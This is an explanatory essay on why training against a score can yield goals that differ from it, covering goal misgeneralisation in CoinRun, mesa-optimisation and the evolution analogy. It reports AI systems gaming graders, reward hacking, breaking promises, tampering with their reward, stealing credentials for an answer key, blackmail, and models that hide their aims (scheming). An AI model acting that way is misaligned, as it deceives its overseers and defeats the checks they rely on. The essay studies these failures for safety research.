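Training against a detector can teach concealment, because a candidate that hides the unwanted behavior gets the same score as one that lacks it. Charles Ofria encountered this in an experiment included in Lehman and colleagues' collection. He was studying how digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves) cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and removed the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

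Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria then made the test use the same random inputs as the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the organisms now evolved to perform them only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment.

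Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent while the organisms were running normally, and removing any that would have copied themselves faster than their ancestors. This left no separate test for the organisms to detect.

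## What goals scored training produces

Ofria's organisms could pass his test and still copy themselves quickly elsewhere, because a score constrains behaviour only in the cases that are scored. Suppose a network steers a robot through mazes, and its training never included ten particular junctions, each with four possible moves. The network could behave at those junctions in 4¹⁰, or about a million, different ways and have the same training score.

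Goals have the same problem. Here a *goal* means whatever outcome a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, including in unfamiliar situations. If an observer is comparing two possible goals, A and B, Bayes' rule gives their relative probability after seeing how the system behaved in training:

P(A | behaviour)/P(B | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | A)/P(behaviour | B)] × [P(A)/P(B)].

If both goals would produce the same behaviour in training, the first factor is 1, and more training behaviour of the same kind doesn't change the ratio. Heading for the exit and heading for the green sign above it are two such goals. Which one a network learns depends on which its design and training method make easier to learn.

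### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to study how well agents perform on new levels. The character starts at the far left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right.

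The researchers trained an agent with PPO on randomly generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward function was not at fault, since it rewarded only reaching the coin.

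A character that runs right often hits the coin by accident, so collecting the coin is weak evidence that the agent was seeking it. In a later repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. The coin was also collected in 55.50% of levels by a baseline that chose at random between running right and two kinds of jump or drop to the right. The trained agent's small lead may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava better.

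When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably, even though ignoring the coin in those levels barely lowers the average score. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits a randomly placed one 55% of the time, and each coin is worth 10 points, it loses an average of 0.02 × 0.45 × 10, or 0.09 points per level. Without those levels, seeking the coin and running right earn the same score. Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and also found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere in it.

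A little variety in training isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agents kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

### Which substitute the agent learned

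In the CoinRun training levels, the coin was always beside a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to run right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time.

PPO's second network, the *critic*, predicted the highest reward at the wall, and its predictions barely changed when a coin was visible. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

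In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When the researchers then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training scores didn't distinguish between seeking yellow objects and seeking lines. A designer who wanted the agent to seek lines would have had to include yellow objects that earned nothing, or lines of other colours.

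A substitute can also be a useful step towards the reward. One agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

An agent that fails in a new situation may be incompetent rather than pursuing the wrong goal, so Langosco and colleagues give a formal test to distinguish the two. They calculate the probability of the agent's path τ under a mixture of goal-directed agents, p_agt(τ), and under a mixture of arbitrary fixed policies, p_dev(τ). They define goal misgeneralisation as low reward with p_agt(τ) larger than p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, one agent walked efficiently to the goal's old position. Its path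 had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the policy mixture. A lower number means a better fit, so the test classed it as pursuing a goal. Another agent had memorised a route and got stuck. Its path scored 72 and 69, so the test classed it as incompetent. The calculation needs a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

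### Objectives inside a trained system

The CoinRun agents were small networks trained from scratch and had no knowledge of rewards or tests. Researchers disagree about what goals the same kind of training produces in more capable systems.

Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), distinguish a system that was optimised for a goal from one that itself optimises for that goal. Training optimises an image classifier for low error, but the classifier does not generally run a search. A network could, however, learn to search by comparing possible actions against some internal standard. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer* and the training algorithm the *base optimizer*. The network's standard may differ from the training score, and making the two match is the problem of *inner alignment*.

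The CoinRun experiments support only part of this account. They show that a network can competently pursue something other than the reward, but a network can learn to move to the right without searching over plans. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against the common assumption that a sufficiently intelligent reinforcement learning agent will end up pursuing reward itself. In the policy gradient, reward only sets the size and sign of the weight change, and the network need not represent reward at all. Turner describes reward as strengthening the computations that led to it.

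His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations active during those successes, which concern rubbish and bins. If the robot later discovers that the button causes the reward, it has no trained tendency to press it. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to care about the button and leave the rubbish lying around.

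In reply to the objection that training selects for high reward, Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded place is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for earning reward, much as the fifth bit spread along with the fourth in the earlier genetic-algorithm example. He adds that natural selection for reproduction did not produce animals that pursue reproduction above all else, a comparison the next section examines.

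Turner limited his claim in two ways. He hadn't analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained language model. He also allowed that training on a broad mix of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since these could help with both mazes and sonnets, whereas a maze-specific skill helps only with mazes. Today's language models meet both conditions, because their pre-training text describes graders and reward functions and developers then train them on many kinds of task. Some people reject Turner's argument even for ordinary reinforcement learning. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target of a broad range of algorithms.

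### Selecting among motives

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's *behavioral selection model* (2025) predicts a system's motives from the behaviour each would produce in training and how strongly training would favour that behaviour. As a rough illustration, suppose a model starts out trying to help the user in 99% of its answers and trying to satisfy the grader in 1%. If both motives earn the same average reward, training should leave these shares unchanged. But if trying to satisfy the grader earns 0.05 more per answer, perhaps because the tests have loopholes, its share grows. Under the KL-penalty formula given earlier, with β = 0.01, its odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and its share reaches 60%.

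Selection can therefore amplify a rare motive if it leads to slightly higher scores, but it can't separate motives that score equally. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that motives behind nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. The post also notes that the model leaves out an important factor, the effect of a system's own reflection on its motives. The calculation above also treats motives as separate candidates with fixed shares, whereas a real network may mix several in a single answer.

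### Counting possible goals

Another argument is based on how many goals would fit the training scores. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives its general form. If there are many more Xs than Ys in some space of possibilities, and nothing strongly favours the Ys, we should expect an X. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed such an argument in a report on *scheming*, in which an AI deceives people about its aims while planning to gain power. A schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, because hiding it would earn good scores whatever the goal was. A system that isn't scheming must have a benign goal, and there seem to be far fewer of those.

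Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They point out that the same argument would predict severe overfitting. Among all the networks that fit a set of training examples, far more give nonsense on new examples than give sensible answers, yet trained networks usually generalise well. Similarly, most of the million ways to behave at the maze junctions described at the start of this section are erratic, but few trained networks would behave like that. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a goal separate from its behaviour.

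Their reply is a good argument against the assumption that training picks a goal at random. The CoinRun results also support it, since Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in agents trained from different random starting points. Training reliably produced one simple rule out of a huge number of possible ones. But it was the wrong rule, so rejecting the counting argument does not show that a system will learn the intended goal. Overfitting is also easier to detect than scheming, because researchers can test a classifier on images it has never seen, whereas a schemer that recognised a test would pass it.

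### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

These positions predict different behaviour from a coding agent that learns its grader's preferences have changed. If training has only strengthened habits such as writing correct code, as in Turner's account, the agent should mostly carry on as before. If training has favoured the motive of satisfying the grader, the agent's behaviour should change with the grader's preferences. A mesa-optimizer with some other objective might also follow the grader, but only while doing so served that objective.

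*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this change directly. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can skip difficult tests out of habit without representing a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as good behaviour earns reward.

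Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt can give weak evidence of reward-seeking. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. But models may disbelieve such text or recognise it as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, papers and other documents. For one copy, the documents described graders that reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other, they reversed the preferences. The measure is

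grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the grader prefers loops).

If the first copy used comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 10%, the gap would be 80 points. A model that followed the user instead would have a negative gap. If reading about comprehensions merely made both copies use them more, the gap would stay near zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, taken before any safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, trended upwards during reinforcement learning. The corresponding gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

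Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint followed the grader in both conditions, and its gap of 78 points is almost five times the early checkpoint's. The gaps are more informative than the rates, because training on documents about honesty may have made every copy more honest. Both of the early checkpoint's rates were well below its rate before that training.

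To check the measure, the researchers trained three models to flatter one authority each. On short Python tasks, the gap correctly identified the favoured authority every time. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Højmark and colleagues' summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that hack training raised the mean gap of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had picked up hacking less strongly.

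These results are hard to explain by task habits alone, since a habit of keeping promises would not depend on the grader. They do not show that the models are reward optimizers in Turner's strict sense, which requires that a model reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The measure also does not distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for itself and one that values it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released.

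### What else a model learns from cheating

A model that earns reward by cheating could learn a few tricks, a general interest in graders, or a broader willingness to misbehave. In earlier work, Betley and colleagues found broad effects after fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code. The model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This spread from a narrow fault to much worse behaviour is called *emergent misalignment*.

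In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking could have a similar effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the design, which they reproduced at the UK's AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The Anthropic team taught a model about certain hacks, either through its prompt or by training it on invented documents. The team then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments, where the hacks worked. Models that learned to use the hacks then misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to coding tests.

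Golechha and colleagues used open models, public programming problems and three known hacks. The table shows rates of misaligned behaviour after training, in per cent. The average covers six evaluations, and the last two columns show the two that contributed most to it. The first three rows come from the runs with the most serious misbehaviour in that setting.

| How the model knew the hacks | Model | Average | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption |
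|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.0 | 18 | 1 |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1 | 4 | 18 |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4 | 27 | 7 |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0 | 39 | 10 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

Hacking was easy to produce in most settings, but broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the worst run, a single evaluation accounted for 10.8 of the 12.8 points of misalignment. That run was more misaligned than a comparison model trained the same way with the hacks disabled, but the difference was not clearly significant. The documents made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which the Anthropic team had not found with its model. In one combined setting, GPT-OSS 120B became less misaligned. The open models may be less prone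 to broader misalignment, since training Olmo 32B on insecure code raised its average misalignment by only about 4 points.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also found differences between model families. After similar training on one set of exploits, GPT-OSS models used new exploits more often whether or not anyone asked them to hack, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

### Permission to cheat

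The Anthropic study also tested a training prompt that permits the hack, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to hack, but it showed less of the wider misbehaviour.

A hack earns the same reward whether or not the prompt permits it, so the difference in what the model learns can't come from the score. It can come from the other factor in the policy gradient, ∇ log π(*y* | prompt), which the reward multiplies and which depends on the prompt. Making the hack more probable may also strengthen a tendency to disobey when the prompt forbids hacking, but when the prompt permits it, the same program is consistent with following instructions.

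*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (Wichers et al., 2025) sketches a simple theory of how this could work. Training raises an unwanted trait to the level that the scorer favours, and a fraction *k* of the change carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose a language model hacks 5% of the time by default and 80% when told to, and the scorer favours hacking every time. Ordinary training raises hacking by 95 percentage points. Training with the instruction raises it by only 20, so with *k* = 1 the model ends up hacking 25% of the time when the instruction is absent, instead of 100%. The theory predicts that instructions which produce more of the unwanted behaviour before training will leave less of it afterwards. It doesn't explain why other kinds of misbehaviour appear or disappear.

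Golechha and colleagues did not reproduce the benefit. They trained Olmo 7B with six different instructions, and the models whose instructions encouraged or allowed hacking were the most misaligned on the two most sensitive evaluations. But they did only one run per instruction. When a reader asked about the apparent conflict with Anthropic's result, they agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to draw a conclusion.

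### Misbehaviour that depends on the context

An inoculated model may have learned the unwanted behaviour and tied it to certain prompts. Tan and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), trained a model on insecure code under an instruction to be malicious. The model behaved well with no instruction, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back, and "You write secure code" did so to some extent.

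Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same pattern with inoculation prompting and two other remedies. For example, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But when they asked for answers formatted as Python strings, which resembled the coding examples, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Further training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations also left misbehaviour that coding cues could trigger.

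With inoculation prompting, even a harmless instruction could act as a trigger if its form resembled the original instruction. The effect was generally weaker when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how developers use the technique in reinforcement learning. These experiments used small, artificial training sets, so the rates are a poor guide to production models, but they show that a test that doesn't resemble the training data can miss what the model has learned.

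The opposite mistake is also possible if developers train on situations that closely resemble the test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* warns that such training can suppress misbehaviour without generalising well to other situations. Every Claude model in the comparison since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on an evaluation in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases. Anthropic also reports improvements on its other alignment tests, which are better evidence of a general change than the perfect score.

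The largest experiment on reward hacking so far produced a model whose misbehaviour depended on whether there was a grader to satisfy. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security evaluations, it stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to obtain an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. The starting model never made such attacks. The trained model would also tamper with its own reward function, and its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to score well.

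The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no way to gain reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. This differs from the broad misbehaviour in Anthropic's 2025 study and is consistent with the model having learned to satisfy graders. The problem was also hard to detect because the model looked normal in most ordinary alignment evaluations.

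## The comparison with natural selection

Human evolution is the only known case in which a process of selection produced minds that can understand the process. Some researchers therefore use it to predict what goals very capable AI systems will get from training. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness in our ancestors.
2. Humans mostly do not aim at inclusive genetic fitness. For example, many use contraception.
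3. So optimising hard for a score need not produce a mind that pursues the score.

*Inclusive genetic fitness* measures how well an organism passes on its genes, through its own offspring and by helping relatives who carry the same genes. The biologist William Hamilton analysed it in 1964. Help to a relative is weighted by relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings. If a bird gives up one chick of its own so that its full sister can raise three extra chicks, its inclusive fitness changes by 3 × 1/2 − 1 = +0.5, so selection can favour the tendency to help.

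A genetic algorithm gives each candidate a fitness score, which then affects how many copies the candidate leaves. In nature, organisms reproduce or fail to without being scored, and biologists work out their fitness afterwards.

### Instincts instead of calculations

Before the 1980s, biologists often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximise inclusive fitness. According to a comment on Nate Soares's essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, few of them meant this literally, and Leda Cosmides and John Tooby explicitly rejected the idea in the late 1980s as they developed evolutionary psychology. On their account, organisms are adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximizers. An animal carries out many separate *adaptations*, each of which evolved to deal with something that affected its ancestors' reproduction, such as food, mates or kin.

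Squirrels are an example in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. A squirrel has an innate compulsion to hoard nuts and may not know that this will provide food later. In a few studies, squirrels failed to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hid. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced, which they would also plug if they understood what their dams were for.

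Such adaptations can stop working when the environment changes, which biologists call *evolutionary mismatch*. For example, the taste for sugar that led our ancestors to nutritious food now leads people to sweets.

### How Yudkowsky and Soares use the argument

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* explains that the book uses evolution to warn against the intuitive idea that developers will end up with friendly AIs if they keep selecting ones that respond in a friendly way. The supplement gives a reason this might fail. A squirrel that hoarded nuts as part of a plan to reproduce would need to understand winter, eating, mating and the links between them. Its ancestors had to survive many winters before any such brain existed, so selection favoured a simple instinct that happened to work.

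Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent, like natural selection, tends to favour whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour. They suggest that rewarding language models for flattering users has left the models with something like a basic drive to flatter, which persists even when a user is at risk of psychosis. The training data is also equally consistent with two aims, helping people and getting them to say they were helped.

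New technology can then turn a small difference into a large one. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that enjoying sweet and fatty food led people to eat healthily until they invented fast food. He expects the helpfulness of today's AIs to break down in a similar way.

Soares separates the modest claim that humans aren't literally maximising fitness from his more controversial claim that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value fitness. The three-step argument above doesn't establish the second claim, because it shows only that a mind's goals can differ from the score, not that the difference will be large or harmful.

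### Whether selection had a target

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala calls it technically incorrect to say that evolution optimised humans for fitness. He imagines breeding 100 moths for a light colour. Each moth has two copies of a colour gene: 36 moths have two light copies, 48 have one light and one dark, and 16 have two dark. The breeder lets all 36 light moths, 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of the dark ones reproduce. The light version of the gene rises from 60% to 67.5% of all copies, and its fitness is about 38% higher than the dark version's. The breeder was selecting for colour, and the fitness figures only measure how strong that selection was.

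In nature, the favoured trait can also change. Dark peppered moths spread in England when factory soot made them harder for birds to see, and light ones returned when pollution fell. Some bacteria make a poison that kills their rivals, along with its antidote. Once every survivor is immune, making the poison wastes energy and selection removes it. The antidote disappears next, and then the poison becomes useful again. Selection can lower average fitness. Bushes that grow trunks can shade out their neighbours, but once every plant has a trunk, all the plants have less energy left for fruit.

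Someone training an image classifier, by contrast, keeps the criterion constant. Sotala therefore thinks an AI is more likely than a human to go on doing what its training selected for.

Defenders reply that the argument holds even without a single, constant target, as long as selection gave humans general drives, such as curiosity and fear of death, which lead to new actions when circumstances change. Our distant ancestors had no way to eradicate a disease, but the same drives later led people to eradicate smallpox. Sotala answers that those ancestors would have understood the motive and might have welcomed the result.

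His account of selection is more accurate than the usual shorthand. But a constant scorer doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal either. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the coin.

### Contraception and children

Sotala also denies that contraception shows humans have abandoned what selection gave them. The desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because a baby needs years of care. Some hunter-gatherers limited their families through infanticide or neglect. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset. On this view, people have always weighed children against other things they want. In a 2022 study he cites, 78% of people either had children or wanted them.

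His critics point out that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, since it comes after a dangerous and demanding pregnancy. They add that a man could easily have hundreds of children by donating sperm, but hardly any men try. Sotala argues that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured using them. Both sides can accept this, because the argument is that selection shapes behaviour in the situations that arise and does not determine it in others.

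Soares asks readers whether they would let someone replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that served their fitness better. He also expects that parents would still love their children if the children moved to silicon and gave up their genomes. Few people would judge either case by its effect on their genetic fitness.

Humans therefore don't aim at inclusive fitness, even if most want children. Sotala makes a good case that human desires have changed little, but the same desires can affect fitness very differently in a world with contraceptives and sperm banks.

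### Human numbers as a success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell judges the result by the whole species. On a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1, he gives humans more than 10,000. He argues that if intelligence often broke the link between brains and reproduction, we might have found the ruins of earlier species that became too intelligent to reproduce. People who don't want children hardly affect his argument, because if too many people stopped having children, genes that make people want them would spread.

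One reply is that selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether the population grows or shrinks. Suppose each organism in a population leaves 1.05 offspring on average. A new gene gives its carriers 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but the carriers also harm everyone around them. When the whole population has the gene, this harm reduces everyone's offspring by 20%. Carriers always leave more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until every organism has it. Each organism then leaves an average of 1.05 × 1.1 × 0.8 ≈ 0.92 offspring, and the population shrinks by about 8% per generation.

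Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and species, which works against such genes. His critics think this effect is much weaker than selection within a species. They also object to choosing the most extreme outcome of a search and then calling it the target, since no search could fail by that standard.

The population figures are weak evidence about AI for two further reasons. First, as Cannell acknowledges, nobody would be here to count humans if they had died out. Second, human history so far is consistent with many possible measures of fitness, including the number of DNA molecules and the number of copies of genetic information in any medium. If people ever moved their minds into computers, the number of DNA molecules could fall to zero while the number of copies in any medium rose sharply.

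Cannell's argument shows that creatures can score very highly without aiming to. But a high score for an AI system is good only if the scorer measures what people want.

### Genes don't set values directly

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that natural selection and AI training alter different things. Selection changes genes, which set up a brain's learning process and its reward circuits. The brain then learns its values over a lifetime. When a person dies, everything they learned is lost except what they passed on through culture.

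The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title is Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly spread to many new areas but its good behaviour will not. Human abilities did leap ahead of genetic evolution, but Pope attributes this to culture, which began to preserve some of the learning that used to be lost at each death. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection takes one step. If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. AI developers have no comparable gain available, because they already put most of their computing power into training the model itself.

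Pope uses the same two levels to explain human goals. A modern child's brain learns from modern rewards, so ancestral and modern humans are more like two training runs of the same system on different data. This differs from the common comparison, which treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. In a related discussion, he adds that our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not favour reward circuits that would teach people to value it. In another essay, *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he similarly argues that evolution couldn't penalise a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can penalise a model's unwanted behaviour.

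His critics reply that gradient descent has no separate set of values to adjust either. It changes whichever weights improve the score, and the developer doesn't know what mechanism will result. Some critics accept that learning within a lifetime is the better comparison but still reach a worrying conclusion. A designer might build the human reward circuits by hand, with a liking for sweet food, an aversion to injury and some curiosity. She would probably not foresee astrology, video games or drugs that people take to suppress the hunger she gave them, even though she chose every reward herself.

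Another objection is that AI systems may be developing a second level of learning. An agent that reasons for a long time before each reward can work things out without any change to its weights. If each token counts as a step, today's long tasks involve perhaps a million steps per reward, far fewer than Pope's billion. Most of what the agent works out also disappears when the task ends, unless it saves notes or developers train on its output. Pope does consider it risky for AIs to refine their own training data repeatedly, since this could carry them away from human values.

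### Whether fitness maximisers would be reassuring

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, questions whether it is bad news that humans care about things other than their genes. He thinks there would be more reason to worry about AI if humans cared only about inclusive fitness. Such people would presumably commit murder whenever it helped their genes, and an AI that resembled them would treat its good behaviour as a means to a high score.

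Garfinkel argues that selection instead produced a strong reluctance to kill, which most people also feel in modern situations. He gives this evidence a B-minus. The reluctance varies between people, can give way to strong incentives, and weakens when the method is unlike anything our ancestors had, such as a drone strike.

A reply to him grants that human evolution is little evidence of danger once we accept the general point that training constrains only the behaviour it tests. The human reluctance to kill is also only slightly reassuring about AI systems, because they learn in very different situations from humans and through different senses.

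### Selective breeding

Selective breeding may be a closer comparison to gradient descent than natural selection is, because a breeder has a purpose and controls the animals' environment. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* uses dogs as its main example. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent should be more precise than breeding, since it adjusts every weight and doesn't have to wait for a useful mutation.

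The essay also explains that dogs are not fully reassuring, because a superintelligent dog might replace humans with ideal owners. Breeders have never had to control an animal that understood their plans better than they did, so we can't tell from dogs whether breeding would still work on such an animal.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich likewise distinguish domestication from natural selection. They doubt that selfish traits will prevail, even in a fiercely competitive market, as long as people deliberately choose which AI systems to keep. But they agree that AIs that reproduced and competed without human supervision could pose a grave danger.

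In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that any method of growing a superintelligence, rather than designing it part by part, is likely to run into complications of some kind. Their case doesn't depend on an exact match with biology, but the claim is much broader than human evolution alone can support.

### Point by point

| | Natural selection | Gradient training of a language model |
|---|---|---|
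| What it alters | Genes, which set up the brain's learning and rewards | The weights that produce the model's behaviour |
| Feedback | Survival and reproduction over a lifetime | An update after each batch, with a derivative for every weight |
| Inspection and revision | None | Developers can test a model, change its data or scorer, and train it again |
| Knowledge of the target | Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness | Models read about human values, developers' aims and graders |
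| Change of environment | Contraceptives spread faster than genes could adapt | Developers choose the training tasks, but users and the model itself create new situations |

The equivalence between small random mutations and gradient descent describes how a search moves, on average, through whatever parameters it has. Natural selection still alters genes that build a learning brain, whereas training alters the weights of the network that acts.

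Frequent feedback lets developers correct many faults that natural selection would leave in place for thousands of years. But training can correct only faults that affect the score, and inspection helps most when someone knows what to look for. Moving the coin in a few training levels largely fixed the CoinRun agents, but a designer who hadn't thought of the problem would have had no reason to move it.

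A model's knowledge of the training target can help or harm. Squirrels can't aim at inclusive fitness because they don't know what it is. A language model can understand what its developers want, which makes it possible for training to make the model want the same thing. It can also understand what the grader rewards, and some of the models in the previous section became more responsive to the grader as training went on. Natural selection hardly ever produced an animal that pursued fitness itself, so human evolution is a poor guide to how often AI training will produce models that pursue their score.

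The environment will probably change for AI systems too. Developers can retrain a model when they notice a problem, whereas natural selection takes generations to respond. But a more capable system can do more things its training never covered, including inventing technology that changes its own situation.

### What follows for AI

Despite these differences, the comparison supports the modest conclusion that a search can favour a score without producing a mind that pursues it. One example is enough to show this, and humans are one on any reasonable reading of the biology. The human case also adds to the experiments with small agents, because an agent in CoinRun may be too simple to understand its reward, whereas many people know that selection shaped them and understand inclusive fitness, yet don't try to maximise it. Pope's objection limits this lesson, because humans acquired the concept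 of fitness long after selection had shaped their reward circuits, while a language model can acquire the relevant concepts during training.

The stronger conclusion, that advanced AI systems will by default acquire goals that are disastrous for people, doesn't follow from human evolution. That conclusion depends on how far a system's goals will depart from the intended ones and how much damage this will do. Feedback, inspection and the model's own knowledge could matter most on these two points. A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* objects that "We train for X and get X" describes what deep learning does all the time. This record is good evidence of how a system will behave on tasks that resemble its training data, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave when it has options that nobody tested.

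The optimistic readings have the same weakness. Human population growth and the lasting desire for children also come from a process with no designer, so they are no better as evidence of how a trained model will behave. Experiments on trained models are more informative because researchers can change one part of the training and see whether the model's goal changes.
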